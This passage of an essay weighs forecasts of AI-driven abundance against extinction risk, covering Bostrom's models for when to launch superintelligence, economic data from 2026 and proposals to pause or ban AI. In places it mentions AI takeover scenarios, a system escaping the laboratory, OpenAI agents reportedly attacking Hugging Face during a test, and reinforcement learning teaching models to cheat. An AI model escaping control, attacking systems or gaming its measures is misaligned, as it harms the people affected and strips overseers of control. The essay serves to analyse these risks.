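Bostrom reported that people who followed the field commonly guessed that engineers would build the first assembler around 2018, give or take a decade, though opinions differed a lot about how much later it might come.

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts on accelerating change, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He predicts that AI will match humans at everything by 2029. By 2045, his date for the singularity, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book. A critical book chapter about him, *Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that diligent people would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029.

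Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to your remaining life for every year that passes. Suppose you would otherwise live another 40 years. If research adds six months each year, you live another 80, and if it adds 0.9 of a year, you live another 400. If it adds a full year, you never run out of years, although an accident could still kill you.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a more cautious scenario, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. It describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. He expected biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after it arrived.

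Amodei bases that number on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks more talented researchers would make such discoveries about ten times as fast. He doubts they could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

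The results would include preventing nearly all infectious disease, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and a century at that rate would cut them by 87%, so he must expect somewhat more than a century of ordinary progress. He thinks mind uploading is possible but will probably take more than ten years.

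He is less sure about poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 per person would rise to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level of about $13,000, and population growth would make catching up take longer.

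In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that AI systems would likely produce new insights in 2026 and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, he wrote, but those robots could then mine the materials, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots, chips and data centres.

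### Which forecasts have come true?

Several of these dates have passed, or are about to.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | 1990 | 2000 | Right, in 1997 |
| Armies commonly use drones | 1999 | 2009 | Right |
| Engineers build the first assembler | 2003 | About 2018, give or take a decade | Nobody has built one so far |
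| Medicine gives Kurzweil the body of a 40-year-old | 2009 | 2024 | Apparently wrong |
| AI systems produce new insights | 2025 | 2026 | Right |
| Robots do real-world tasks | 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI matches humans at everything | 2005 | 2029 | Not yet due |

Amodei's date is harder to judge because he gave 2026 only as the earliest possibility. In January 2026 he expected his "country of geniuses" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Today's best systems meet part of his definition, since they have helped prove famous unsolved theorems. He also required them to surpass Nobel Prize winners in biology and write extremely good novels, and it is less clear that they do either.

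Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, though some independent estimates were much lower. This sample is too small to settle the question, but in it the forecasts about computers did well and those about bodies and molecules did badly. This weakens the hopeful scenarios, because most of what they promise is physical. It also weakens the extinction scenarios that depend on nanotechnology, although a hostile superintelligence might be able to cause extinction with ordinary factories and robots.

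### What would people do all day?

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) gives no dates. He assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, then considers what he calls "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*).

He distinguishes several levels of success. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that in the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, scarcity and illness remain, but the government shares things fairly and everyone has good health care. At a deeper level, machines do all the paid work. In the deepest kind, human effort has no practical use. You wouldn't need to exercise or study, because a pill would keep you fitter than the gym and a machine could put knowledge straight into your brain. People could also change their own desires to avoid boredom.

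This is worse than unemployment in one respect, because someone who retires can still take up running for their health or help look after a grandchild. Bostrom finds that many activities we think we value for themselves lose some of their appeal when they aren't useful (Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*).

Much of his answer is that other people can still give us a purpose. If your friend wants *you* to come to the party, a machine can't go in your place. Amodei similarly points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that it doesn't seem to bother them much. He spends plenty of time swimming and playing video games, and doesn't mind that somebody else is better at them.

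I find this fairly convincing for hobbies and friendships, but less so for people whose main satisfaction comes from being needed, such as nurses. Still, people would face a lack of purpose only if they were alive and well.

### The same machine, with different goals

The hopeful scenarios have much in common with the five premises of the extinction argument.

| Question | Extinction argument | Scenarios of abundance |
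|---|---|---|
| Will someone build a machine far more capable than people? | Yes | Yes |
| Will its goals be right? | They may be wrong | Yes, because its makers solve the problem first |
| Will it gather resources and power? | Yes, for its own goal | Yes, on people's behalf |
| Could it defeat humanity? | Yes | Perhaps, but it would not try |
| What happens to people? | They die | They live longer and become much richer |
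| Who directs it? | Nobody, once it has taken over | Its users, its owners or elected governments |
| How fast does it arrive? | Perhaps too fast to correct a mistake | Usually over years, with time to adjust |

The scenarios of abundance and the extinction argument both assume an AI that can transform the physical world. If an AI can run every mine and factory without human workers, it could supply people with almost anything, but it could also keep running without them. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable therefore makes both outcomes more likely. Someone who rejects the extinction argument because they think no machine could ever do such things has the same reason to doubt that AI will let people live to 150.

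The main disagreement is about the machine's goals, and the hopeful writers say little about how to get them right. Amodei sets the problem aside, writing that if the AI is unaligned, "we're back to talking about risks". Altman makes solving alignment the first of two steps but doesn't explain how to do it. This is reasonable in essays about what success would look like, but it means the essays provide no evidence that success is likely. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Amodei's company said the company had no plan yet for superintelligence.

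They also disagree about speed. Amodei rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days, because it would have to wait for experiments, data, construction and human permission. If he is right, people would have more time to notice a machine with the wrong goals. But he also expects the machine to gradually find ways around those delays, which would bring both the cures and the danger sooner. Kurzweil responds to the danger by predicting that people will merge with the machines, so nobody will have to direct them from outside.

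### Great proofs, small effects on output

In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom had raised American output (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). He attributed a rise of about 0.3% to the construction of data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which don't add to American output. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

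This estimate leaves out the effects of AI once the data centres are running. Furman thinks AI has begun to make workers more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, using data mostly up to June. They report that most firms use AI little or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes.

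A stricter measure of productivity is even less promising. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but that productivity grew by only 0.07% after economists removed the effects of extra equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines. This measure is noisy over a single year, so the result can't rule out a modest benefit from AI.

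Optimists reply that the gains come late. Firms first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, so their productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. In February a Stanford AI expert said the rise had begun, after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

Furman accepts part of this. He told Feng Difan (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and are gaining a lot from it, while others have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. He expects American productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Over ten years, those three rates would raise output per hour by 16%, 28% and 159%.

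The proofs and the economic figures are more consistent than they seem. Mathematics needs almost nothing except thought, and a computer can check the answer, whereas a new drug needs cells, animals, patients, factories and doctors willing to prescribe it. Amodei's own list of things that limit intelligence would lead us to expect rapid progress in mathematics and much slower progress in most of the economy.

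The figures for 2026 are good evidence against abundance in the next year or two, but weak evidence about a superintelligence with millions of robots, because nothing like that exists to measure. They also don't make an AI takeover much less likely, since a machine could become dangerous in computer networks long before it made groceries cheaper.

### What would still be scarce?

Suppose a family spends 30% of its income on things AI can't make cheaper, mainly the land under its home, and the price of everything else falls by 99%. The same purchases now take 30.7% of its income. By this measure the family is a little over three times as well off, and making everything else free would hardly raise that figure. It could spend its savings on a huge number of manufactured goods. But if every family spent its savings on a home near the sea, the price of seaside land would rise until most families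 couldn't afford it.

Energy is less fixed than land, because people can build more solar panels and reactors. Altman expects the price of intelligence to fall close to the price of the electricity it uses. But Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that building the data centres, power systems and chips needed will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. Waste heat also limits how much energy people can use on Earth.

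Status can't become plentiful. A Smith blog post on *Deep Utopia* points out that only so many people can go to Oxford or Harvard. If everyone became twice as clever, the universities would still turn most applicants away. Bostrom noticed this in 2003 and recommended putting less emphasis on enhancements such as extra height, which mostly help one person at another's expense. Being healthy, by contrast, benefits you even if everyone else is healthy too.

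Uploading could even bring scarcity back. Bostrom warned that uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, so resources might run out quickly unless someone regulated the copying. If one upload and all its copies copied themselves once a day, after 33 days they would outnumber the people on Earth. Each would need computing power and might expect a vote.

### Who would get it?

Even a huge increase in output could leave most people poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of land and capital receive 40. Machines then raise output to 1,000 but do nearly all the work, so workers' share falls to 3%. Workers now receive 30 units, half as much as before, and owners receive 970.

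In the same example, a little redistribution would fix this. A 10% tax on the owners would raise 97 units. Added to the workers' 30, that makes 127, more than twice their original income. In a *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Peter McCluskey suggests that income from capital and land could provide luxury for all, if things go well. The difficulty is getting the owners to pay once they no longer need the workers, and keeping a government that can make them.

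None of the hopeful writers thinks this will happen by itself. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that technology can increase wealth but doesn't settle the "hard old political problem" of how to divide it. Amodei hopes that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but thinks this will take a great deal of work. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. Altman proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and keeping it from becoming too concentrated in any person, company or country.

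So far the gains are fairly concentrated. Furman found that seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Many people own small stakes in those companies through their pensions, but few own enough to live on the returns.

### Between plenty and extinction

A superintelligence could do exactly what its makers want and still bring abundance only to them. In the FAQ, Bostrom counted this as an existential disaster even if nobody died, because almost everyone would permanently miss the benefits of becoming posthuman. The owners might or might not let other people live modestly. Solving alignment would not prevent this and might make it easier, since a perfectly obedient machine would be very useful to a dictator.

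People might also be extremely well off without being in charge. Amodei mentions, as one possibility among several, an economy run by AI systems that give people resources based on the systems' own judgement of what makes sense to reward. He says this judgement would ultimately come from human values, and admits that all such schemes have many possible problems. The arrangement would amount to a takeover if people could no longer change the rules or replace the systems when they disliked how they were treated.

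AI progress could also stall, or governments could stop it. Or AI could keep solving mathematical problems but change the physical world only slowly. At Furman's 2.5% a year, output per hour would be about 3.4 times as high after fifty years, compared with 2.1 times at the old rate. Most people would consider that a good half-century, but transhumanists would be deeply disappointed, because people would still grow old and die. By Bostrom's definition, such slow progress would be an existential disaster only if it became permanent, because after a mere delay people could still build the machine.

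## Is the prospect of abundance worth the risk?

The answer depends on whose lives count, so transhumanists who agree about the technology and the chance of extinction can still disagree about whether to hurry. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count, so creating new people adds no value by itself. Bostrom has published a calculation for each view, and the two support nearly opposite conclusions.

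### Counting everyone who might ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, one star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses about 10²⁹ possible lives. For readers who doubt that computers could run minds, Bostrom also estimated the loss for biological people. With ten billion of them around each star, it would be more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

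Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor building everything as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout, raising humanity's chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Most writers now use his phrase "astronomical waste" for what extinction would lose rather than what delay would lose, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term.

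The conclusion holds even without simulated minds or other galaxies. If humanity had only another 10,000 years at its present size, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a century's delay.

But ten million years is about 400,000 generations, and on this view all of them should accept dying of old age in return for that one percentage point. Many people find this absurd. A couple who decide not to have a child don't harm anyone, so it is hard to see who suffers if humanity never creates 10³⁸ strangers. Yet if everyone alive became infertile but lived happily to the end, most people would call it a terrible loss, which is hard to explain on the person-affecting view.

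The impersonal view also doesn't favour waiting forever, because never building the technology would itself be an existential disaster. A pause that cuts the risk from AI by three percentage points isn't worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of becoming permanent.

### Counting the people alive now

Many transhumanists start from the number of people who die while humanity waits for superintelligence. When Bostrom finished the *Transhumanist FAQ* in 2003, about 150,000 people were dying every day, or roughly a million a week. If a superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, building it a week sooner might save most of the people who would otherwise die that week.

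Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* already acknowledged that someone who holds the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive now die of old age before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this tradeoff in a series of models. Bostrom puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

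His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately, *L* the number of years people can expect to live if it doesn't, and *m* the number they can expect without it. Launching gives (1 − *p*)*L* years on average, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *m*, which means *p* < 1 − *m*/*L*.

With *m* = 40 and *L* = 1,400, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

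The 40 years is roughly worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. For the 1,400 years, Bostrom assumes that medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Raising *m* to 50 years would lower the limit only to 96%, but if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, so that *L* was 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% therefore mostly reflects the assumption that success brings more than a thousand extra years of life.

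The average also doesn't show who gets those years. If a tenth of humanity received the treatment and everyone else still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%, but nine people in ten would face the risk and gain nothing. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefited. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

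Bostrom replied to a reader that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The model shows only when launching raises life expectancy and leaves out the option of launching later.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

In his next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Rearranged, his formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

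*p*\* = (*d* − 1/*L*)/(*d* + *r*).

Here *d* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and *r* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If this work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With *d* = 1/40, *p*\* is then about 19%.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
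|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a mistake that a LessWrong reader spotted.)

Very fast safety work keeps the wait short because it finishes quickly, and very slow work often isn't worth waiting for. But launching after a short wait may still be dangerous. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch under the model is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%, an expected toll of about 1.5 billion people.

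Bostrom makes waiting look worse than it is by giving everyone the same yearly chance of dying, 1 in 40, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The real total is lower because most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die next year. If *d* is the real death rate, about 0.8%, then under the formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. The death rate would rise a little as today's population aged, but the wait from a starting risk of 20% would still be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

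In a simple count of expected deaths, whether a pause is better than launching now depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, or 1.6 billion expected deaths in a population of eight billion. During a ten-year pause, about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes. If the pause cut the risk to 2%, the launch would add about 150 million expected deaths, for a total of 770 million. That is over 800 million fewer than launching now, even without counting future generations. If the pause cut the risk only to 15%, the total would be about 1.7 billion, slightly worse than launching now. The two options break even if the pause cuts the risk to about 13%.

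On the impersonal view, cutting the risk from 20% to 15% would easily be worth a ten-year pause, as long as the pause eventually ended. People with different views about future generations can therefore still agree on a pause if they expect it to work very well, but they disagree when they expect it to help only a little.

### What the fuller models add

Bostrom then adds three more considerations. Many people give less weight to benefits in the distant future. They may expect life after superintelligence to be better as well as longer. They may also value the first extra decade more than the hundredth, which is why few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. The table shows how the wait changes as he adds them, assuming safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

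| Model | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| As above, and life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| As above, and extra years matter less the more you have | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Using the real death rate makes less difference in these versions, because people who discount the future are impatient whatever their risk of dying. In the third row, using the real rate would lengthen the waits by about two and four years.

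A more elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow as they run out of easy problems. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for just under four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A 20% risk would fall to 14% after four months, 10% after 16 months and 8% after a little over six years. For a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 16 months.

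If developers could also speed up the work before AGI, doing so is often the best choice under the model. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI ten years away and a starting risk of 20%, the best plan would be to skip the ten years and then pause for 16 months.

The advice depends on that early burst of safety progress, and he assumed the rates rather than measuring them. Developers did learn a lot in 2026 by replaying incidents with the actual AI models. But his model counts a catastrophe only at launch, which assumes that a finished superintelligence is harmless while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the main model involved was released. If a much more capable system could escape from the laboratory, the period of study before launch would be one of the most dangerous stages.

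In another version, Bostrom lets developers test the system and decide as results come in. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He assumes the tests are crude, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times in five. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge ignore bad results.

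The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the earlier formula implies that someone with a 5% yearly chance of dying, roughly that of an 80-year-old, does best with a launch when the risk is about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until the risk is far lower.

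Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait. One objection is that someone who has had seventy good years has had a full life. Bostrom answers that old age seems less worth extending mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

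### Whose decision is it?

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected on LessWrong that the models leave out things people want, such as for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. He also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, as if a planner decided when to operate.

Bostrom answered that this was not the stance he "would all-things-considered endorse". He sees it as one position in a "moral parliament", which gives some weight to each of several ethical theories, and he thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He added that people's love for their children is a reason to wait and their love for their parents a reason to hurry. He also said the patient in the surgery comparison would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the options could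 help.

The answer about parents and children covers only people who are already alive, not the wish that humanity should continue. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, pointed out that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and might have driven humanity extinct. He also complained that the paper often drops its qualifications, such as by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying that this assumes a particular moral view. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than about all possible future people. That is probably true, but a government can care much less about future generations than about current citizens and still care a great deal about extinction.

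Another reader calculated how much a little concern for the future would change the optimal wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own lifespans do best to wait eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 years. The reader supposed that people would give up 10% of that for the sake of all future generations. They would then wait about 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction would be about 6% instead of 19%. The case for a short wait is therefore fragile, since most people would probably accept that sacrifice to make their descendants' existence more likely.

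Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a long life. Bostrom agreed that a longer wait would be worthwhile if there were progress in anti-ageing medicine, or in preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. In his paper's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, so it might make sense to postpone AGI for fifty years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One reader added that some outcomes are worse than death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few cruel people might keep others alive in permanent servitude, which would count as a success in the simplest model.

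Bostrom's paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had learned much of what he believes about AI from Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without informed consent from, at the very least, a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He expects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom's paper states that it covers only existing people, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions after publishing them.

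The accusation seems too harsh, since philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and the paper says it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But the objection about consent is serious. A heart patient risks only his own life, whereas nobody could opt out of the extinction risk from a launch, even someone who would refuse the 1,400-year life that a successful one might offer. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient with a year to live, though that patient would die of a disease and not from a risk that other people chose to take.

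### Pausing, limiting or banning

Even a pause that makes sense on paper could go wrong. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen:

- Work might move to secret projects, the military or less careful countries.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress after the pause is more sudden.
- Enforcing a pause might require a worldwide system of surveillance that later supports a tyranny.
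- A temporary pause might harden into a permanent ban.
- If warnings come too early and nothing bad happens, people may ignore later ones.

A LessWrong reader replied that several of these describe a failed pause. That is fair, but anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail.

Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself once a rival catches up. It would also be short, since he thinks today's leads amount to only a few months. A pause ordered by one government could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban with inspections would make cheating harder, though he thinks it would be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking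 that their biggest data centres are idle.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This resembles Bostrom's version with tests, because the evidence determines how long companies wait. But Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which a person who accepted a 19% risk of extinction to live longer would not say.

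They suggested basing the limits on how well a model predicts text, the measure from Pachocki's November post. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure is incomplete and easy to game, and that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be a bad result for a safety rule, because reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat.

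The limits would also need to cover models that companies use only internally. A rule that applied only to released products would leave out the systems doing AI research, which might be the first to become dangerous.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

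A ban makes most sense to someone who thinks the risk is very high and that safety research is making little progress. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best never to launch superintelligence if the risk stays at 99%. At lower risks, people who hope to benefit from superintelligence would want the law to specify what evidence would end the ban. An American law also can't stop other countries from building it, so it might reduce the risk much less than an international agreement with the same rules.

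The narrower ban seems more compatible with the hope of abundance. It could allow AI systems that design drugs or run factories, while slowing the process most likely to produce a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. It would be hard to enforce, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and lawmakers would have to decide how much human direction is enough.
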